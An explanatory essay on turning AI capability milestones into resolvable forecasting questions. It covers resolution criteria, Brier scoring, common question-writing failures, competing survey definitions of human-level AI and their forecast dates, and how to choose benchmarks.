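# Turning AI capability milestones into forecasting questions that can be resolved

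## What a forecasting question about an AI milestone has to settle

AI forecasting means estimating when AI systems will reach particular levels of ability, called milestones. Beating the world chess champion was one milestone, and doing every paid job better and more cheaply than people would be another. Forecasters usually work with forecasting questions, which describe a future event or quantity and ask for probabilities. Each question has resolution criteria, the written conditions that later decide its answer. Operationalising a vague idea such as "human-level AI" means replacing it with conditions that somebody can check.

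Prominent forecasts sometimes leave the milestone undefined. In October 2026, the investor Nathan Benaich's *The State of AI Report 2026* introduced the ninth edition of an annual survey of AI research, business and policy. The survey's makers predict the year ahead and later grade their predictions. The last of the nine predictions on the survey's page *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) is, in full, "AGI 2027." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. People define the term very differently, and the prediction doesn't define it. At the end of 2027, one reader could claim that AGI had arrived and another that it was years away, and the prediction would give them no criterion for settling the disagreement.

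The State of AI Report (2026) requires every prediction to have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", and the next edition marks it as a hit, a partial or a miss. The report's team has graded 69 predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. One of the misses was a prediction that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents' purchases while spending on AI-agent advertising reached $5 billion. The team could establish neither figure, so it marked the prediction wrong, and the reason for that grade is clear. A 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion without major alternatives was harder to grade. A year later the team gave itself a partial, with the comment "Yes, but not entirely clear how to evaluate this."

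The Korean blogger Jason Lee, in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), sorted the nine predictions by how easily an outsider could grade them from public material. Lee rated four easy, two middling, two hard, and "AGI 2027" impossible. Lee also offers a reason for leaving AGI undefined, which is that the choice of definition determines the date. Experts on the LEAP survey panel, which uses a strict written definition, gave a median of 2050, while a loose enough definition would put AGI in the past. That dependence seems a better reason to ask several questions with different definitions than to ask one with none.

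### Question formats and how to score them

A hypothetical milestone, such as a robot that can clean up a stranger's kitchen, could become a yes/no, date, or numeric question. The yes/no question might be "Will a robot pass this cleaning test before January 1, 2030?" Forecasters answer it with one probability, which can range from 0.1% to 99.9% on the public forecasting site Metaculus. The date question might be "When will a robot first pass?" and the numeric question "What will the best robot score on January 1, 2030?" Forecasters answer these by spreading probability over possible dates or scores.

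Someone whose date forecast puts a 35% probability on the milestone arriving before January 1, 2030 has also answered the yes/no question for that date, but a single probability for 2030 doesn't give the probability for 2035. Graders can also measure how far off a numeric forecast was, which they can't do with a claim like "AGI 2027". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group including Kokotajlo had deliberately filled with numbers. They estimated that progress on the quantitative measures was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and by July 2026 they put it nearer 75%.

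The Brier score is a common way to grade forecasts on yes/no questions. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to yes, and o is 1 if the outcome is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the outcome is yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is no. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Graders average the scores over many questions.

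Under this rule, where lower scores are better, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

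In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI models forecast 1,499 questions about events in late 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an average Brier score of 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.149, where lower is better. About 29% of the questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who knew that rate in advance and gave 29% every time would have scored about 0.21.

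You can learn very little about a forecaster from one outcome. Suppose the right probability is always 70%. A forecaster who always says 60% gets a Brier score only 0.01 worse per question, on average, than one who always says 70%. On any single question, the 60% forecaster scores either 0.07 worse or 0.13 better. It takes roughly 340 independent questions for the average gap to reach two standard errors from zero. There aren't that many major AI milestones, so a badly built question about one wastes a scarce chance to compare forecasters.

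### The parts of a milestone question

A milestone question has seven things to fix. Here they are for the kitchen robot.

| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Event | A robot on general sale cleans up kitchens about as well as professional cleaners do |
| Tasks | 50 family kitchens after a meal for four, none of them known to the robot's maker, with a 40-point checklist |
| Human comparison | The median score of 20 professional cleaners in the same kitchens |
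| Threshold | The robot's average score is at least 95% of the cleaners' median |
| Test conditions | One attempt per kitchen, at most two hours, no remote operator |
| Deadline | Before January 1, 2030 (UTC) |
| Resolver | A testing institute that the question names; if nobody has run the test by the deadline, a panel, also named, judges whether any robot on sale would have passed |

The kitchens and the checklist together form a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The cleaners' measured score is the human baseline. For a software system, the test conditions would include the harness, which is the software around the model and sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts.

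Small changes to these entries can change the answer. If the cleaners' median score is 38 out of 40, a threshold of 95% of the median is 36.1, and a robot that averages 36.5 passes. The same robot would fail if the question required it to match the median, or if the threshold were 95% of the best cleaner's score and that cleaner had scored 40. Allowing a remote operator to take over in difficult moments might bring the date forward by years.

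In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks writers to settle edge cases in advance and to name a fallback in case a data source disappears. It also recommends the clairvoyance test, from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria came true. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on this test. The clairvoyant would have to ask what counts as a goal, just as they would have to ask what counts as AGI in "AGI 2027".

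The resolver is the person, panel or program that applies the criteria, and the choice of resolver matters even when the criteria contain numbers. In 2021 the State of AI team predicted that small hybrid models would match a score of 90.88% on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The State of AI Report scorecard lists the prediction as a hit, but the model it cites scored 89.53% and had about a fifth as many parameters as the record holder, so it missed on both counts. The team's current definition gives a partial when a model approaches a threshold but does not cross it, so this prediction looks like a partial at best.

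### Whether the answer tells you about the thing you care about

A clear question can still be uninformative. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, proposed that a good indicator is almost certain to resolve yes if the important event happens or is near, and almost certain to resolve no otherwise.

Suppose E, the claim that "by 2030, robots can take over most paid house cleaning", has a 20% chance of being true. A poor question for testing E would be whether any company will publish a video of its robot cleaning up a kitchen. If E is true, such a video is nearly certain, say 95%. But companies can stage videos, so suppose the chance is 40% even if E is false. The probability of a yes is then 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.51. A yes raises the probability of E from 20% to 0.19 / 0.51, or 37%, so E is still more likely false than true.

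If we use the test from the table instead, we can keep P(Y given E) at 95% and assume that a robot that could not take over most house cleaning would have only a 5% chance of passing. The probability of a yes is then 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23, and the probability of E after a yes is 0.19 / 0.23, or 83%. The improvement comes entirely from raising P(not Y given not E) from 60% to 95%.

How near to 1 is near enough for Dafoe's condition depends on how likely E was in the first place. If E's initial probability had been 2% instead of 20%, passing the same careful test would raise it only to 28%, because most passes would be false alarms. Milestones that forecasters think very unlikely by the deadline therefore need stricter tests than those they give even odds.

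### Six ways for a question to fail

In 2019 a small company called Parallel tried to produce a large number of forecasting questions about AI. In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber introduced the project's database of 76 questions about AI progress, its dictionary of shared definitions, and its council of researchers to help settle hard cases. The team found that most earlier public attempts at AI questions, and many of its own, went wrong in a few recurring ways, which it listed in *Best practices for question writing*.

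The most familiar problem is ambiguity, where a word in the question has several reasonable readings. Parallel gives "AGI" as an example, but ordinary words can be just as ambiguous. Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. When the bet came due, the bettors could not agree on what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant. They appointed an arbiter, who was still not certain of the verdict after giving it.

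A question is underspecified when its criteria have a gap, which can happen even if every word is clear. Suppose a question resolves yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than human transcribers. If an article then finds that the software makes fewer errors on recordings of business meetings but more on most other kinds of speech, the criteria don't determine how the question resolves.

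A spurious resolution is an outcome that meets the letter of the criteria but not their purpose. For example, "Will an AI lab have been nationalized by 2024?" would resolve yes if the US government took over a failing carmaker that happened to own a self-driving research division. A question can also resolve no even though the event it asks about has happened. Gil recounts a prediction market on whether North Korea would launch a missile, which relied on the US Department of Defense for confirmation. North Korea launched one, but the Department declined to confirm the details that the contract required, and the market paid out on no. Metaculus tries to prevent this in its question checklist by assuming that a question is about the true answer, and that the named source is a means of finding it, unless the writer stresses otherwise.

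Trivial pathways, where an unrelated cause largely decides the outcome, are harder to spot because nothing in the wording is wrong. Parallel's example is "How sample efficient will the best Dota 2 RL agent be in 2020?" Dota 2 is a team video game, and an RL (reinforcement learning) agent is a program that learns by trial and error. Sample efficiency means how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People often compare it in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. An agent that needs 10,000 games to reach a level that a person reaches in 10 is three orders of magnitude less sample-efficient than the person.

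The question was flawed because few organisations were likely to train such an agent at all. OpenAI trained its version, OpenAI Five, in a single run from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In April 2019 OpenAI announced a four-day public trial as the agent's "final test", and the run ended the day after the trial closed. A forecaster's best approach was therefore to guess whether OpenAI would build another one, with little regard to how hard the game is to learn.

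In the kitchen robot example, suppose the table had no fallback panel and there were only a 50% chance that anybody would pay for the test. The probability of a yes would fall from 23% to 11.5%, although the robots would be exactly as good as before. A no would also be much weaker evidence against E. It would lower the probability of E from 20% to only 12%, rather than to about 1% as it would with the panel, because if robots really can clean, the most likely reason for a no is that nobody tested them.

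A badly chosen parameter can make a forecasting question uninformative. Parallel considered asking when 100% of jobs will be automatable, at up to 10,000 times the cost of an employee. A single occupation that is hard to automate (the team suggests underwater basket weaving) could delay that date by decades, and a threshold of 99.999% might give a very different answer. A parameter can also make the answer obvious in advance. There is no use in asking whether the world will invest less than $100 trillion in AI research in a year, though thresholds in the tens of billions of dollars would have been worth asking about in 2019. Dafoe advised aiming for events with intermediate probabilities, ideally near 50%, because their outcomes are the most informative.

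Finally, some questions reward misreporting. Suppose a forecaster who privately believes 10% is asked "Will the world end in 2024?" If the world ends, nobody will be left to score the forecast, so the forecaster cares only about the case in which it survives. In that case the Brier score is p², where p is the reported probability and a lower score is better, so the best report is the lowest probability the site accepts. The Brier score normally rewards honest forecasts, but it fails here because one of the two outcomes prevents scoring. Questions about AI catastrophe have the same problem.

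### Why operationalisation remained an unsolved problem

The 2019 team called operationalisation an unsolved problem. For example, the question "Will there be a slow take-off?", meaning whether AI will transform the world gradually, is very important, but nobody could grade it. Forecasters could check whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year, but that is probably too far off for ordinary forecasting practice to help. They could check sooner whether somebody had, by the end of 2020, built a player of the video game StarCraft II as strong as DeepMind's AlphaStar for under $10,000 of computing, but the answer was only loosely connected with take-off.

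*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that most early AI forecasts did badly, perhaps because their targets were so vague. The exception it gives is a forecast by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess ratings already gave them a measurable target. But as an indicator of general machine intelligence, the chess result did poorly on Dafoe's test, because it came decades before anything like general ability appeared.

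Gil points out that when a writer cannot find criteria that are both precise and faithful to the question's purpose, some ambiguity may help, provided that a trusted arbiter can rule by the spirit of the question. This is only a partial solution, because forecasters must then predict how the arbiter will rule as well as what will happen.

Producing enough questions was also a problem. Writing and testing a single question could take many hours, and the team at Parallel guessed that a thorough picture of AI progress might involve between 1,400 and 42,000 separate uncertainties. By comparison, the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had covered about 500 questions in four years. To reduce the work, Parallel published *The AI Forecasting Dictionary* (2019), a free set of definitions that any question could use. Its entry for "automatable", for instance, specifies the human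 comparison (the median-skilled employee), the machine's training time (six months or less) and the cost ceiling (10,000 times the employee's). Question writers cite the dictionary with a version number so that later improvements to a definition don't change a question that people have already answered.

AI has since made questions much easier to draft. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents read news articles and company forecasts, propose questions, add resolution criteria, and filter out the weak ones. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 survived. An expert checked a sample of 100 by hand, from which the team estimates that about 4% of the surviving questions were impossible to resolve properly, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The questions had a horizon of about three months and were mostly about policy, markets and world affairs, where official sources tend to publish the answer.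 The automatic filters covered ambiguity, resolvability, and whether research and good judgement would improve a forecast, but not Dafoe's condition that a yes should be good evidence of some larger event.

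## How the wording of "AI outperforms humans" changes the forecast

Several research groups have replaced "AI outperforms humans" with written definitions, and the central forecast dates for these definitions range from the late 2020s to 2116. Two of the definitions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which the research project AI Impacts asks people who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect various milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the 2023 results. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, respondents had to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror.

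A third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (generalists with very good forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the human cost.

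The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, defines two milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) at least matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines "virtually all" to mean that the AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it had a large tech company's resources and three months to prepare.

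| Milestone | Work covered | Human standard | Cost limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, physical ones included | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Feasible |
| FAOL | Every occupation, physical ones included | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Machines could be built |
| LEAP's AGI | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Five times the human cost | Commercially available |
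| Automated Coder | Coding at an AI company | The company's engineers, working without AI | 5% of the company's computing power | Exists |
| TED-AI | 95% of US remote jobs | Top experts | Half of US AI computing power must be enough for any 10% of these jobs | Exists |

An AI that outperformed every lawyer and programmer but couldn't control a robot might be a TED-AI, and it might be AGI by LEAP's definition. It wouldn't be HLMI, because HLMI also covers physical work such as wiring houses and performing surgery.

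The cost limits can move a date by a few years. Suppose an AI can do a job for five times what a person costs, and the AI's cost halves every year. The AI already meets LEAP's limit, but it needs another 2.3 years (log₂ 5) to become as cheap as the person, as HLMI requires.

The word "every" can matter more. If 500 occupations each had an independent 99% chance of being automatable by some date, the probability that all 500 would be automatable is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, while the probability that at least 95% of them would be is almost 100%. Real occupations aren't independent, because an advance that helps automate one usually helps automate others, so the true difference would be smaller.

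In the Automated Coder milestone, the company compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI. Engineers who use AI may still do better than either, so a company that has an Automated Coder might have good reason to keep its staff.

### Feasible, existing, on sale and in use

Suppose that in 2030 a rich laboratory could build the kitchen-cleaning robot from the previous section within a year if it wanted to. The robot is feasible in 2030. It exists in 2032, when a prototype works, and it is commercially available in 2034, when people can buy one. It is widely adopted in 2045, when robots clean most kitchens. A forecaster could correctly give any of these four dates for the robot's arrival.

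For 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, AI Impacts counts a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could implement it in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. Under this definition, a milestone can't be missed only because nobody bothers to build the system. But if nobody builds it, there may be nothing to observe when the question comes due. The HLMI wording is less consistent. Respondents had to "think feasibility, not adoption", but AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the same question as one about the probability of HLMI "existing".

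LEAP's condition that the system be commercially available excludes any system that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic, for instance, deployed its Mythos Preview model internally on February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7. A six-week gap could matter to a forecast for 2027, though hardly to one for 2050, and a company might withhold a much stronger system for much longer.

None of the five definitions requires adoption. Forecasts can also differ in what they assume about politics. In a summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not made clear whether its dates were for what would actually happen or for what would happen if nothing slowed AI down. Its supplementary materials implied an adjustment for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. The group now forecasts what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically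 feasible. If a government halted AI development for ten years, the forecast dates could be badly wrong even if the group had judged the technology correctly.

### The gap between HLMI and FAOL

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, offering $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded. AI Impacts randomly gave 1,714 of them the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question. Each of these respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

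The average curve for HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. For FAOL, it reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116, which is 69 years later than for HLMI.

The order of these dates is as strange as the gap between them. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least about as high as the chance of HLMI, but the respondents put it far lower.

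Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups were large, AI Impacts assigned people to them at random, and the gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but mention two differences between the questions that might matter.

Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". If people expect wars or other disasters, this would make HLMI look closer than FAOL. But a straight line between HLMI's 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047 gives about 30% for 2037, when FAOL is at 10%. For disruption to explain this gap by preventing automation, its probability d must satisfy 0.3 × (1 − d) = 0.1, so d is two thirds. It is hard to believe that AI researchers expected a two-thirds chance of such a disaster within 14 years.

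The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. People in the FAOL group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and finally gave a date for full automation. Someone who has just pictured the job that is hardest to automate will probably give a later date than someone who has only read the words "every task". Nobody can check this from the survey's data, because everyone in the FAOL group answered the questions in the same order. A future survey could test it by asking a random half of the group about full automation without the earlier questions.

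Respondents may also have misread the questions. "Task" may suggest something done at a computer, while "occupation" suggests a whole job, including its physical parts, and "automating" an occupation can sound as if its workers have already been replaced. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this last mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, where they write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability. Under the survey's instructions, capability alone was enough. Respondents spent about a quarter of an hour on the entire survey and could easily have made the same mistake.

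Another, more technical reason not to take 2116 literally is that half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Their curves for the 2110s come from the shape of the gamma distribution, not from any probabilities they gave.

The survey also asked people how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the direct HLMI forecast of 24 years than to the FAOL forecast of 93. I would be wrong to treat 2047 and 2116 as careful forecasts of two different events, so neither date deserves much weight unless it is presented with the other.

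AI Impacts has since presented a 2024 wave of the survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, under the headline "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Forecasters still widely quote the 2023 medians, although they are no longer the newest.

A looser definition doesn't always produce an earlier date. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The median answer was 2060. Researchers surveyed in 2016 were given the stricter HLMI wording, which includes "every task" and a cost condition, and the same method of analysis puts their median at 2058. Many respondents may have been forecasting human-level AI in general, regardless of the exact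 wording. The same team also asked the strict question again of 49 people who had answered it in 2016. Their median moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

A forecaster with settled beliefs has a single curve that gives the probability of HLMI by each year. You can ask when the curve reaches 50% or how high it is in a particular year, and both answers should fit the same curve.

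In practice the answers differ greatly. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Their combined forecast put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their forecast put it 34 years away, in about 2057. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, when people who named years gave timelines 57% shorter than people who named probabilities.

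Perhaps people who are unsure give a low probability to any year they are offered, but choose a year they can imagine when asked when the probability will reach 50%. The effect is larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI median between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That shift still looks real, because both surveys combined the two formats. Even the half of the 2023 respondents with the later forecast, at 34 years, expected HLMI sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

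AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that every survey keeps several versions of a question because of this sensitivity, and recommends treating the results as rough estimates. Anyone comparing two published dates should first check which format produced each.

### Why LEAP and the AI Futures Project are decades apart

In LEAP's eighth wave (April 20 to May 11, 2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expect this if it happens. The median expert gave 80%, with a median year of 2050, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

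The year 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it is easy to misquote. Combining the two medians gives a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of AGI by 2050. An overall chance of 50% corresponds to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5% on the conditional curve, halfway between the 2050 and 2065 points, at about 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

An answer to this question also combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misinterpreted an earlier LEAP question about the panel's views. The LEAP team corrected the wording of its report but stood by its main findings.

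The AI Futures Project's dates were much earlier. Its April 2026 model gave a median for an Automated Coder of June 2028 with Daniel Kokotajlo's assumptions and November 2029 with Eli Lifland's. An Automated Coder only has to write software, so we would expect it before LEAP's AGI. TED-AI is a fairer comparison. Lifland's median for it was January 2035 at the start of the year, and in April the group made its TED-AI dates about a year and a half earlier, which suggests mid-2033. That is still about 24 years before LEAP's overall forecast of 2057.

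The difference in definitions can't easily explain a gap of that size. Each is stricter in some respects, since LEAP's requires the system to be on sale and succeed in every occupation, while TED-AI must match the top experts and automate whole jobs. The AI Futures Project's assumption of maximum speed would add some difference. But around the start of 2026, Lifland expected an Automated Coder in mid-2032 and TED-AI only two and a half years later. If Lifland expects so little time between automating coding and automating nearly all cognitive work, switching from TED-AI to LEAP's AGI would probably add years rather than decades to the forecast.

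Beliefs about progress differ enough to account for most of the gap. LEAP's panelists also forecast when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The best AI managed 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, so reaching eight hours would take about 2.4 doublings. At Lifland's assumed doubling time of 4.5 months, that would take 11 months, until March 2027. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. These forecasts all use the same definition, yet the experts expected to wait more than four times as long as Lifland's rate implies. Multiplying Lifland's seven-year wait for TED-AI by the same factor would move his forecast to the late 2050s, close to the experts' date for AGI. The same crude calculation gives about 2043 for superforecasters, so definitions could explain more of the gap in their case.

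The balance is different within the AI Futures Project. In a reply to a reader, one of its forecasters explained the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's model dates for an Automated Coder by changing Kokotajlo's assumptions one at a time. Using Lifland's pace of progress made the date 4 months later, moving it from June to October 2028. To qualify in Kokotajlo's model, an AI must be able to complete coding tasks that would take a human a year, while Lifland's figure is 125 years. Switching to Lifland's figure as well added another 14 months, moving the date to December 2029, within a month of Lifland's own. The two forecasters use the same written definition but disagree about what level of measured ability would satisfy it, partly because they interpret it differently and partly because they have different beliefs about what coding at an AI company involves.

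Other evidence suggests that better definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues conclude that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different timelines. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by the AI company Anthropic in which 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI could handle at least four fifths of their own job by then, compared with only 5% of US workers. The Nobel result is the cleaner comparison because the two groups have different jobs, so the question about their own work asked them to date different milestones.

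Recent results favour the faster forecasts, at least in the short run. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In LEAP's survey, the median expert expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

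However, a good short-term record doesn't show whose long-term forecast is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 had predicted progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about how much those scores mean for the rest of the economy.

LEAP's spring forecasts also predate a wave of revisions. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers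 without AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people reconsidering their dates after the same estimate. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a narrower milestone than AGI, so its 2027 date doesn't directly contradict LEAP's 2050.

### Whether AGI is worth forecasting at all

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rejected the exercise in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argued that no capability threshold will bring sudden economic effects, because businesses and institutions need years to find uses for a technology and reorganise around it. On this view, even a correct date for AGI would be little help to a government or a company in deciding what to do that year.

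By contrast, in many of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI that automates AI research soon produces AI that is better than people at nearly everything. If its forecasters are right, the main milestones will come within a few years of one another, and a date for any of them is a useful warning about the rest. But capability, sale and adoption could be decades apart if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, and then no single date can stand for all of them. How useful an AGI forecast is therefore depends partly on how fast you expect AI to change the world, which is one of the things people hope to learn from such forecasts.

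A flawed question can still be useful if people keep asking it. AI Impacts has barely changed its wording since 2016, so it can measure changes in opinion even if the dates are unreliable. Sarma and colleagues likewise trust the general movement towards earlier dates more than any particular date. But forecasts don't always move in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI median moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the FAOL median moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164.

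A strict milestone can also come too late to be a warning. HLMI requires machines to beat people at every task, including physical ones. AI could take over most research, or cause a catastrophe, while people are still better at some kinds of manual work.

For reasons like these, the AI Futures Project has mostly abandoned the term AGI in favour of narrower milestones, and uses it only as a loose name for the whole group. The narrower milestones have problems too. One reader objected that no company really faces the choice that defines an Automated Coder, so nobody could settle a dispute by watching what companies do. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the weakness and asked for a better idea, since the alternatives it had considered all seemed worse. Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its payroll. Accountants could check the comparison, but it measures adoption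 and prices as well as ability.

Sarma and colleagues would rather governments prepare for several possible futures and agree in advance on signs that should make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI systems independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Each sign would still need its own definition, but people could observe them well before having to agree on whether AGI had arrived.

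## Choosing the benchmark

For software, the measure of a milestone is usually a benchmark. A forecaster needs more from a benchmark than a researcher comparing two current models does, because the test must still work when the question closes, perhaps years later. Scores must rise with the ability the question is about, and there must be no easy way to raise them without it. The best systems must still have room to improve when the question closes. Somebody reliable must also keep running the test and publishing the results.

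Benchmarks run out of room to improve faster than most question writers expect. In December 2025, the top score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, was 18.8%. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported 97.6% for its model GPT-6 Astra, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A question about the top score at the end of 2026 can no longer be used to distinguish forecasters who expected progress this fast from those who expected much faster progress. In late October, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that the year's best score on another benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, would fall between 94.4% and 98.3%. Todd found that most forecasters underestimated recent progress, so a benchmark that seems to have enough room for a three-year question probably has too little.

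### Metaculus's question about weakly general AI

On January 18, 2020, Metaculus opened a question that asks when developers will first build, test and announce a "weakly general" AI system. About 1,800 people have since forecast it. To qualify, a system must meet four conditions.

| Condition | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass the kind of Turing test that would earn the Loebner Prize's silver medal |
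| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set such as WinoGrande, or on a comparable set where people score at least 90% |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of human students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015–2020, working only from images of the pages |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Learn this Atari game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play |

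In a Turing test, judges converse with a hidden program and a hidden person and try to tell which is which. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. The SAT is an American university admissions exam.

One unified system has to do all four things. It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays. This rule excludes a set of specialised programs wired together just to pass the test.

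The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest with a silver medal for the first program that judges couldn't tell from a person in a typed conversation. No program ever won the medal. According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, the contest was last held in 2019, in a very different format without judges. Metaculus nevertheless opened a separate question in September 2021, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous a month after opening it.

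The weakly general AI question outlasted the contest because it requires only a test of the same type. But forecasters now have to guess how strict that test would be. Traders on the prediction market *AGI When?* discussed a five-minute test in which people picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If that test is enough, AI met the condition some time ago. Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the condition more strictly, as requiring reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. An older question that the criteria link to, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had closed with a forecast of 60% and was still unresolved in December 2024.

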